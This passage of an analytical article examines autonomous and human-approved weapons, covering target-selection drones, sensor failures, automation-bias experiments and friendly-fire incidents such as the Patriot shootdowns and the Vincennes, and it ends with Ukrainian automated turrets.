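| The same soldier with both hands raised and the rifle on the ground | Unarmed person | No, the soldier is surrendering |
| The same soldier unconscious, still holding the rifle | Armed person | No |
| A badly wounded soldier who is still shooting | Armed person | Yes |
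| A villager with a rifle where many civilians carry one | Armed person | No, unless taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Someone in ordinary clothes directing mortar fire by phone | Unarmed person | Yes, while doing so |

Sorting people into "armed person" and "unarmed person" wrongly makes the unconscious soldier and the villager targets, and wrongly excludes the mortar spotter. The labels work best when uniformed armies fight on ground that civilians have left, and worst in a civil war, where fighters and farmers may wear the same clothes and carry the same rifles, and where soldiers must by law treat a person as a civilian if in doubt.

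For those wars the article suggests holding fire until a person does something violent, such as pointing a weapon at friendly troops. A machine may be better placed than a soldier to follow this rule, because waiting too long risks only the gun rather than a soldier's life, at least if nobody is standing behind it. The rule would protect most armed civilians, but the software would still have to work out what the person was aiming at, which is the difficulty in Sharkey's example of the goatherd and the wolf.

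The article's main reply to critics is that an autonomous weapon has to judge about as well as a soldier would in a similar situation, not perfectly. The law assesses soldiers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams, is held to a higher standard than a pilot flying over it. On this view, a gun with a poor camera isn't unlawful simply because it can't tell that someone is wounded.

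The reply is right that perfection is the wrong standard. People also shoot the wrong targets, as happened on Ramos's order in Khowst. But a guard at a post and a gun firing by itself are not quite in a "similar situation", because the guard can move to get a better view and draw on outside information. The law also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and asking an operator who is already sitting at the gun's screen is usually feasible.

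The article compares its imaginary quadcopter with a bomb that would kill everyone in the headquarters, including five to ten civilians, and finds the quadcopter better. But at a border fence, the alternative to a gun that fires by itself is the same gun with a person approving each target. Removing that approval would be justified only if the gun alone did about as well as the gun and operator together.

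### The Swedish drone that chose its own target

In September 2026 several news sites reported that a drone in Sweden had picked a target and attacked it without a person's approval. It was an ALMA, a cheap attack drone from BAE Systems Bofors, and ran software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which draws on TechRadar, gives the fullest account. In January 2026 the drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it.

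People had set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never had to use it. Amir (2026) adds in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. According to Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the software ran on a small onboard computer and needed no outside communications, which fits with the link being only a precaution.

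The software chose the target using a formula. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how its software scores each detected object on criteria that people can set for the mission, then sends the drone towards the object with the highest score. If the drone loses sight of that object, it flies to the last known position and searches again. This account covers a winter demonstration at Karlskoga, but it names a different airframe, and the targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. It may therefore describe another flight with much the same software.

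The test is a working example of advance authorisation. People set the area with a map, limited the period to a single flight and listed the types of vehicle that could be targeted. The machine then selected the individual vehicle, which made the drone autonomous by the American definition. The test shows that cheap hardware can carry out such an order from start to finish.

The test is much weaker evidence that the drone could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Everything inside the mapped area of the closed test range was presumably safe to hit, so the people who drew the map had already protected bystanders, mainly by choosing where to put the boundary. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says an autonomous anti-tank weapon might attack civilian construction vehicles by mistake, and an armoured engineering vehicle can look a lot like one. Parking an ordinary bulldozer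 inside the boundary would have made the test more informative.

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration video that showed the abbreviated name of a military vehicle with an identification probability of 89% before an automatic attack. That number is the program's own confidence score. If it were accurate, about one in nine objects labelled at that level would be something else. Such scores can also be badly wrong in conditions that the training pictures didn't cover.

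Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to InternetUA. Radars give off a distinctive signal, but the Swedish drone had to identify its target by appearance, as a sentry gun would have to do with people. AI may already be choosing targets in combat. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026.

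### Weather, decoys and unfamiliar places

Drone recognition systems are often tested on pictures taken in good weather. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) found in *Beyond Clear Skies* that collections of real drone pictures contain almost no falling rain, snow or fog. Drone-vs-Bird, one of the best known, has 85,904 images, and none shows any of the three. A high score on those pictures is therefore poor evidence of how a gun would perform in a snowstorm.

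To fill the gap, they used a game engine to make 55,187 artificial pictures of drones in cities, in different seasons and weather. Each bad-weather picture has a matching one from the same flight in clear conditions, so a drop in the score can only come from the weather or season. Training on the artificial pictures reduced both missed drones and false alarms in tests on real ones. But the real pictures showed summer and winter scenery with little visible rain or fog, so it is uncertain how much the training would help in a real storm. Scaleout reports that heavy fog at Karlskoga "challenged" its detection models, but gives no figures.

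A program can also fail because its training left out a whole kind of harmless object. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes a detector that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. It told working links from ordinary background signals with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each) of 99.2%. Despite this score, it falsely reported a connected drone in 30 of 60 scans when the testers switched on a controller with no drone connected, a situation missing from the training data.

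Changing the place or the camera can have a similar effect. *SimD3* (2026) presents artificial training pictures that include birds and drones with payloads, yet detectors still had difficulty with two sets of real pictures they hadn't seen. Some thermal videos carry aiming marks or text, and Lenhard and colleagues warn that programs may learn to rely on these. Sound detectors have a related problem, which *EchoHawk* (2026) calls session-level data leakage. If clips from one recording session end up in both the training and test data, a program can score well by recognising the session's background noise instead of the drone.

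Scaleout says that developers can use new sensor data to adapt a model from desert to city within a day, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026). This would be useful in a war, but the program on the weapon may then differ from the one that passed the test. Scaleout's system can send updated models to whole swarms "without manual intervention", so a mistake in one update could reach every drone at once.

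Unlike weather, an enemy will try to deceive the software. Army Recognition reports that several quadcopters struck an inflatable tank in a demonstration by the drone software company Auterion. The report doesn't establish that software chose the tank, so it isn't evidence that a decoy deceived a machine, but it does illustrate how cheaply someone can imitate a target's outline. A counter-drone gun that fires by itself could waste its ammunition on foam gliders while armed drones came in behind them. A careful operator might notice that the gliders never changed course, though a good enough decoy would fool a person too.

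### What a convincing trial would measure

An independent tester would first fix the software version and the alarm threshold, so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) is a good model. It set thresholds that produced false alarms on 1% or 5% of background recordings, then kept them fixed while measuring false alarms on traffic noise and other unfamiliar sounds. It also reported how detection varied with distance, which matters for a gun because a drone detected at 50 metres may be too close to stop.

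Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be far too high for a sensor that runs continuously. At that rate, a microphone system that checked one-second clips nonstop would raise about 860 false alarms a day. A useful report would give the number of false alarms per day at a real site as well as percentages, and count how many would have led to a shot.

The trial would need far more harmless objects than targets. In the earlier example, the gun needed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to match the operator and machine together. Showing that rate with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 harmless objects without one false alarm. A thousand frames of the same gull would count as roughly one object, because the program would probably make the same mistake in all of them.

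Testers would also need to include cases that makers' demonstrations tend to leave out, such as friendly drones of the same model as the enemy's, fog, decoys and a site the developers had never visited. They would run the same scenes with the software alone, with operators alone and with both together. This would fairly test the claim that a machine can match a soldier, provided the operators had the radios, patrol schedules and second cameras they would have in service.

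All this is practical for birds, and a few weeks beside a rubbish tip would supply most of the 3,000. It is much harder for people, because testers would need thousands of staged surrenders, injuries and innocent crossings by different people, in different clothes and light. Even then, volunteers who know the gun is unloaded may not move like people who are afraid it will fire.

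## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

A gun that waits for approval fires at the wrong target only if a person approves the machine's mistake. The earlier calculation made the approval step look very valuable because it assumed that operators would approve only a tenth of false alarms. Experiments suggest that people approve more than that, though the results depend heavily on whether they can check the target for themselves.

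Psychologists have mostly studied two ways the human check can fail. An operator may stop paying attention during a long, quiet watch, or may pay attention but accept a wrong recommendation because it comes from a machine.

### Attention during long watches

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for submarines missed more and more blips as their patrols went on, although they were highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review of research on sentry duty, describes his experiment. People watched a blank clock face for two hours while a pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and they had to press a key when they noticed. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which applies such research to tank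 crews.

Later studies found similar declines in realistic jobs, but not in every case. In one that See reviews, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live display of the North American air defence command, and operators' performance fell over time only on the midnight shift. In another, 42 security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half hour and 60% in the second.

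The experiment most like guarding a border post had only 11 participants, all soldiers. In *Effects of Intermittent Stimuli on Marksmanship and Vigilance During Simulated Sentry Duty*, McBride, Johnson and colleagues (2001) had them stand at a rifle simulator for three hours at a time. Twelve targets appeared during each half hour, half of them friendly, and each stayed in view for six seconds. The soldiers pressed a key when they saw a target and then fired if it was an enemy. They noticed 94% to 96% of targets, and they became no worse at telling friend from enemy as the watch went on. But their reactions slowed after the first half hour and kept slowing.

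Slower reactions hardly matter when the operator of a border gun has ten minutes to deal with a lone walker, but much more with a gun like Edda, which has about three seconds to stop a fast drone. The soldiers took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average just to press the key.

The steady friend-or-foe results are weaker evidence than they look, because a small red light marked each friendly target. The soldiers also saw 24 targets an hour, while See notes that real sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without seeing anything significant. People detect rare signals less accurately.

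An automated sentry gun's software monitors the area, so the operator only has to respond to alarms. This should help, but people can miss alarms too. In 2012, three protesters broke through the perimeter of a uranium store at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They set off alarms in the central system that guards were monitoring, but nobody detected the breach for more than two hours.

In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research and find that people on long watches often report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms. Researchers still disagree about whether people become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, become worse at telling signals from background, or stop looking. Such lapses may let an intruder past a gun that needs human approval to fire, but if the human can only veto a shot, they can let the gun shoot a farmer. This research is therefore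 a better argument against replacing approval with a veto than against approval itself.

### The aircraft experiment in nine countries

Automation bias threatens the approval step more directly than inattention does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

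The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

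People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how much the advice influenced them, because random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, and people seldom change an answer when the advice confirms it. When the advice disagreed with them, they probably changed their answer more than 40% of the time.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more also recognise its limits. The 16% estimate is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants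 answered both questions in the AI quiz correctly.

Half the advice was right, so changing an answer could correct a mistake. Knowledge of AI seemed to help people decide which advice to take. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little AI background changed their answers for the better about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

People switched after AI advice more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. These rounds gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Even the shorter limit of seven seconds is longer than the roughly four seconds an operator would have for each drone if seven arrived together.

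A bigger problem is that most participants could barely do the task. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about people who can't recognise the target than about a trained operator who can.

### West Point cadets

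In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the visible parts of the aircraft.

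When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and attitudes towards it. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

Even the higher figures leave out some of the machine's mistakes that a person would miss. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and the operator independently makes the same error, the operator approves the shot without changing an answer. The practice scores give a rough idea of how often this would happen.

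| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice, in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Wrong without advice, in practice | 23% | 48% |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Machine's mistakes that would get through (rough estimate) | 31% | 66% |

The last row adds the two rows above it. On this estimate, cadets would catch about two-thirds of the machine's mistakes and civilians about one-third. In the earlier example, software raised 100 false alarms over several months, and operators were assumed to approve 10 of them. Operators who performed like the cadets would approve about 31 wrongful engagements, compared with 100 if the gun fired at every alarm.

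The estimate could be too low, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. It could also be too high for a gun whose false alarms are mostly crows, which are much easier to recognise than an enemy's wing shape.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but their comparison with civilians cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. The cadets were also students in an introductory international relations course, not gunners.

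The training did not seem to make cadets more willing to accept good advice. They kept their own answer when the advice was right in 44.4% of the easier AI rounds, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues treat this as unwarranted distrust of the algorithm. But judging by the number of rounds counted, the figures seem to include people whose first answer was already right, and so probably overstate how much good advice people refused.

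Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. For civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which is fair given what the cadets knew. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so trusting the tested adviser more did not help them. Operators who respond in the same way to a maker's claims or an on-screen confidence score will approve more mistakes if those claims or scores are too optimistic.

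### When people cannot look again

People deferred to a machine much more in the simulated drone strikes of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change the answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

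When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, little better than tossing a coin. They had as long as they wanted to think, and the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. So automation bias does not require time pressure, and warning operators that the software is fallible may do little to prevent it.

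People were less likely to reverse their decision when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. This is mildly reassuring for automated guns, because the most serious mistake is to be persuaded to shoot someone harmless. People who kept their first answer despite the robot had also been more confident in it (66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed theirs).

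Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to model how armed forces identify targets. Participants had to rely on memory of a glimpse lasting less than a second, while the cadets could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide. The experiments also differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with people deferring to a machine most when they can't check its answer. A gun operator whose console shows only a map marker labelled "drone" is in much the same position as Holbrook's volunteers, while one with a clear live picture is closer to the cadets.

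### From the laboratory to a gun crew

None of the people in these experiments was in danger. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that findings about people and robots in civilian life may not carry over to combat, where stress, injury and the loss of a leader change how people decide. The effect on approvals is hard to predict. An operator under attack may approve sooner, because rejecting a hostile drone as a target could be fatal, while approving a wrong target may only destroy a friendly quadcopter. An operator guarding a fence from safety has more reason to hesitate, because a mistake might kill a villager.

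The machines in the experiments were also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept. People might learn to distrust such a machine, although the participants received no feedback during the test rounds. People may check a reliable machine less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

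This matters most for counter-drone guns during a large attack. In the earlier example of a ten-minute swarm, more than 99% of alarms were real, so an operator could correctly approve dozens in a row and then approve a friendly helicopter out of habit. Most alarms from a gun beside a quiet fence are false, so its operators may refuse a real target out of habit.

In both the aircraft and drone-strike tasks, people gave their own answer before they received advice, whereas a gun's operator usually sees the software's label first and may then look for features that confirm it. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias in a gun crew, at least where the software is usually right.

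### What improves the check

Some critics argue that human approval achieves little or nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Green's view that there is no empirical evidence that human oversight improves algorithmic decisions. It also cites Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

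That comparison sets a high standard, because the better of the two may be the person. The same review found that combining people and AI improved results where the AI was no better than people, and worsened them where the AI was better. On that evidence, approval is most useful for tasks that machines do badly, such as judging the intentions of someone crossing a fence. It may do harm where software is more accurate than an operator, as it could be with a fast missile. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, which also suggests that approval has some value.

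The best-supported improvement is to make operators verify the target independently. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, found that the most effective designs made people question and check the machine's output. Explanations were less dependable. Those that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

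An operator could check a gun's target independently using a second camera at a different angle, or a radar track to compare with the picture. Repeating the software's own image with a box around the target adds much less, because whatever misled the software may also mislead the operator. The console could also prompt operators for their own judgement before it shows the label, as the experiments did. Requiring a reason for each approval might have a similar effect, but these studies did not test it. If operators can pick the reason from a menu, they may soon select "hostile drone" out of habit.

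Some remedies for inattention are simple. Klein and Feltmate recount Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay close attention had no effect. In the experiment by McBride and colleagues, occasional vibrations from a pager on the belt kept the soldiers' reactions from slowing significantly. McBride and colleagues also cite earlier sentry experiments in which the caffeine in about two cups of coffee sped up detection, and in which caffeine reduced mistakes in telling friend from enemy. According to See, pairs of operators also detect more targets than single operators.

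Feedback is harder to provide in service, because an operator who refuses an alarm may never find out what set it off. A unit could mix test targets with known answers into the real ones, as the researchers did with the live air defence display. *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* reports that a related method improved vigilance in people watching for an intruder in military uniform at an industrial site. Test targets would also let the unit measure how often its operators approve a wrong label, which it cannot learn from approval records alone. The gun would need a reliable way to block firing during each test, and the tests would have to stop during an attack.

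Training can help for longer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals do better afterwards, even when signals become rare. Gun operators could practise with software that makes many more mistakes than the real system, but the instructor would have to point out each mistake, or operators might learn to repeat it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

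The evidence for giving each operator fewer things to watch is more mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which people monitoring three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. But in other experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed some signals throughout.

The case for giving each operator fewer targets is stronger when each target needs a decision within seconds. If two operators split a group of seven drones, they would have about eight seconds per drone instead of four, enough to check a second camera or call a neighbouring unit about some of them. But the second operator would add to the cost of a gun that armies buy partly because it is cheap to use and needs few soldiers.

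## Accidents and combat use

According to official investigations of air-defence accidents, the crews, unlike the volunteers in those experiments, believed a missile was about to hit them. They had a few minutes or less to decide whether to fire. Most of the weapons involved launch missiles, but they divide the work between software and crew much as an automated gun does.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

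The software in Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, classifies each radar track by speed, height and path. Like the Phalanx, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it launches by itself.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary.

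A person approved that shot, but almost all the information available to the crew came from the system that had misclassified the jet. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no link to a headquarters with a wider view of the sky. According to the summary, the Army also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had the crew waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it, but waiting would have seemed very dangerous to a crew that believed the system's classification.

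Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes the second shootdown, on 2 April, in which nobody gave an order to fire. A Patriot battery near Karbala had its launchers on standby when a track appeared that looked like a ballistic missile. Headquarters told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", meaning that the crew should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer launched two missiles as soon as the launchers could fire. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

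Because of the mode setting, an order to prepare also served as approval to fire. A separate approval step might have saved White, since nobody had yet decided to shoot, although such a step had not saved the Tornado's crew ten days earlier.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board reported that Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had worked badly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised Patriot's "largely automatic" operation, in which crews were trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each missile engaged. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

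John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, examined the accidents at the Army's request. By his count, two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, published by CNAS in 2017, Hawley blames designers for automating tasks without considering what would be left for the crew, and the Army for then giving crews too little training because the system seemed to run mostly on its own. A crew that seldom practises judging tracks for itself has little basis for overruling the computer. On this analysis, switching a battery to semi-automatic achieves little unless the Army also trains people to recognise when the computer has misidentified a track.

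### A Phalanx burst in the Persian Gulf

On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards a group of ships that included the American battleship Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that confuses radar. The frigate Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. They injured nobody, according to the Pentagon's list of friendly-fire incidents from the war.

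The Pentagon's account does not explain why a chaff cloud drifting with the wind passed the gun's speed test. An operator who had to approve the shot might have known that the Missouri had just launched chaff, and might have noticed the battleship in the line of fire. But the crew had a good reason to leave the gun in automatic mode, because a real missile was in the air.

Michael Riley, the air-warfare officer on the British destroyer Gloucester, had little more than a minute to decide whether a fast radar contact was a Silkworm missile or an American A-6 attack aircraft returning by the same route. He correctly judged it a missile, and the ship shot it down. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein suggests that Riley had noticed the contact first appearing unusually far from the coast, as a very low-flying object would. Riley could not explain his judgement, so an engineer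 would have had trouble writing it into a program beforehand.

### How the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the Airbus was climbing along a commercial air route and sending a civilian IFF code.

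The crew gave the captain, William Rogers, different information. One operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because the equipment was still pointed at Bandar Abbas and had picked up another aircraft there. Others then called out that the approaching aircraft was descending and speeding up. The large displays in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so he relied on those calls. He gave permission to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

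Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. Fogarty's report suggests that stress, fixation on the task and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. After someone said "F-14", the crew seems to have interpreted later information to fit that label.

People replaced the machine's correct answer with a wrong one, which differs from automation bias. The case is good evidence for automating part of the check, because software could have compared successive altitudes and warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. It is weaker evidence for letting software fire. A climbing aircraft with a civilian code could still be hostile, and somebody would have to decide in advance how much doubt should stop a launch.

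The frigate Sides was also tracking the airliner, and its captain, David Carlson, wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the aircraft had not seemed a threat. The Sides was not in a gunfight, which probably made it easier to assess the aircraft calmly. The two captains could have compared their assessments if the Vincennes crew had asked for a second opinion before firing.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

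In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the shots came about a minute apart and that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

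Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as another cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many of the usual safeguards had failed. The ship's IFF system had broken down repeatedly, but the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also failed several times. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had forced the crew to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots, and the surveillance aircraft overhead had radar trouble too.

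The crew therefore treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the jet, when the equipment was the cause. People aboard also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The person who approves firing is supposed to supplement the sensors with this kind of outside information, but that night the information was wrong.

Station HYPO's blog analysis *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* suggests that someone on the Gettysburg correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. A blog is weaker evidence than the Navy's investigation, but the account fits U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which found that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", meaning people willing to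 speak up when something seems wrong.

After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's legal adviser noticed that the supposed missile had a friendly track. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and the second missile had launched long before then. A person can stop a repeated mistake only if they learn of the first one before the next shot is approved.

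Investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They also blamed faulty equipment and poor preparation, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. TWZ reports that the Navy found the IFF software problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

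A chain of approvals can also lead to a shot that the person in charge never intended. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how this happened one night aboard an American warship. The tactical action officer asked how soon the crew would be ready, then gave an order to engage. An operator who could hear jets preparing to launch thought it "sounded 'real-world'". The operator pressed the button that authorised firing, selected two missiles, told a colleague and fired, all within about two minutes of the officer's question. When the colleague reported the launch, the officer was astonished. Each person had completed a step correctly, but nobody had confirmed that they all understood the steps in the same way.

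### How many turrets guard Kyiv

No accident report exists for Ukraine's automated turrets. Most public information about them comes from the government that uses them and the platform that raises money for them, so it is much less complete than the evidence on the Patriot or the Gettysburg.

The best-known model is Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun on a trailer-mounted turret that can turn in any direction. Radar gives it a target's approximate position and a camera locks on. Software then works out the target's speed and path, corrects for air resistance and aims ahead of it. By May 2025 one prototype had shot down four Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia uses most, according to Kabachynskyi, in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?*

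President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 4 October 2026 that at least 12 turrets were in place across Kyiv and that eight more would go to the surrounding region, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). The next day the government's fundraising platform, UNITED24 (2026), reported more than 12 in Kyiv. In August it had reported another five with an anti-aircraft battalion in the Sumy region, near the Russian border, but only one of those was on combat duty.

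Those figures add up to at least 25 turrets delivered or promised. UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* gives $3.3 million for 22, or $150,000 each, so either other money paid for the rest or the announcements overlap. Other models are also in service. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast* (2026), the head of the Kyiv region said in June that new turrets had shot down targets during an attack with 656 drones, but did not name the model.

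### The range of a machine gun

The developers keep Sky Sentinel's maximum range secret. Kyiv Post puts the effective range against aircraft of the turret's gun, the 12.7 mm M2 Browning, at about 1.5 kilometres. At that range each turret covers about seven square kilometres, so 12 turrets cover at most 85 square kilometres, or roughly a tenth of Kyiv. Thirty turrets, the top of the developers' estimate for protecting a city, would cover about a quarter.

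The turrets must therefore guard particular places. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer who works in the defence industry, told NV that they stand near important infrastructure and engage drones on their final approach. Drones often fly lower there and may slow down to aim, as one did while attacking a bridge in Kyiv. Khrapchynskyi also describes drones flying into a cloud of shrapnel, which sounds more like a cannon firing exploding shells than Sky Sentinel, since Kabachynskyi says the turret fires conventional bullets.

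The short range leaves little time. A Shahed flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 27 seconds to cross 1.5 kilometres, while a target at 800 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the developers mention, takes less than seven. Early detection can make up for that speed. If the radar picked up the faster target at ten kilometres, an operator would have another 38 seconds to approve the engagement before the target came within range, though hills, buildings or several targets at once would reduce that time.

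### Who permits the turrets to fire

Ukrainian accounts of this vary, and some cover different turrets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* is about a compact model for the front line. *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, published by the fundraising platform UNITED24's news outlet, is about the Sky Sentinel.

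| Account | Turret | What it says about firing |
|---|---|---|
| Kabachynskyi, May 2025 | Sky Sentinel, then in early combat tests | It detects, tracks and fires "All on its own" |
| Head of the Kyiv region, in Euromaidan Press, June 2026 | Unnamed turrets near Kyiv | They are "automated remote-controlled turrets" |
| UNITED24, October 2026 | Sky Sentinel in Kyiv | It uses AI for "automated fire control" |
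| UNITED24 Media, October 2026 | Sky Sentinel | The operator "simply monitors the system" |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, undated | Compact turret at the front | The operator confirms the engagement with one button press |

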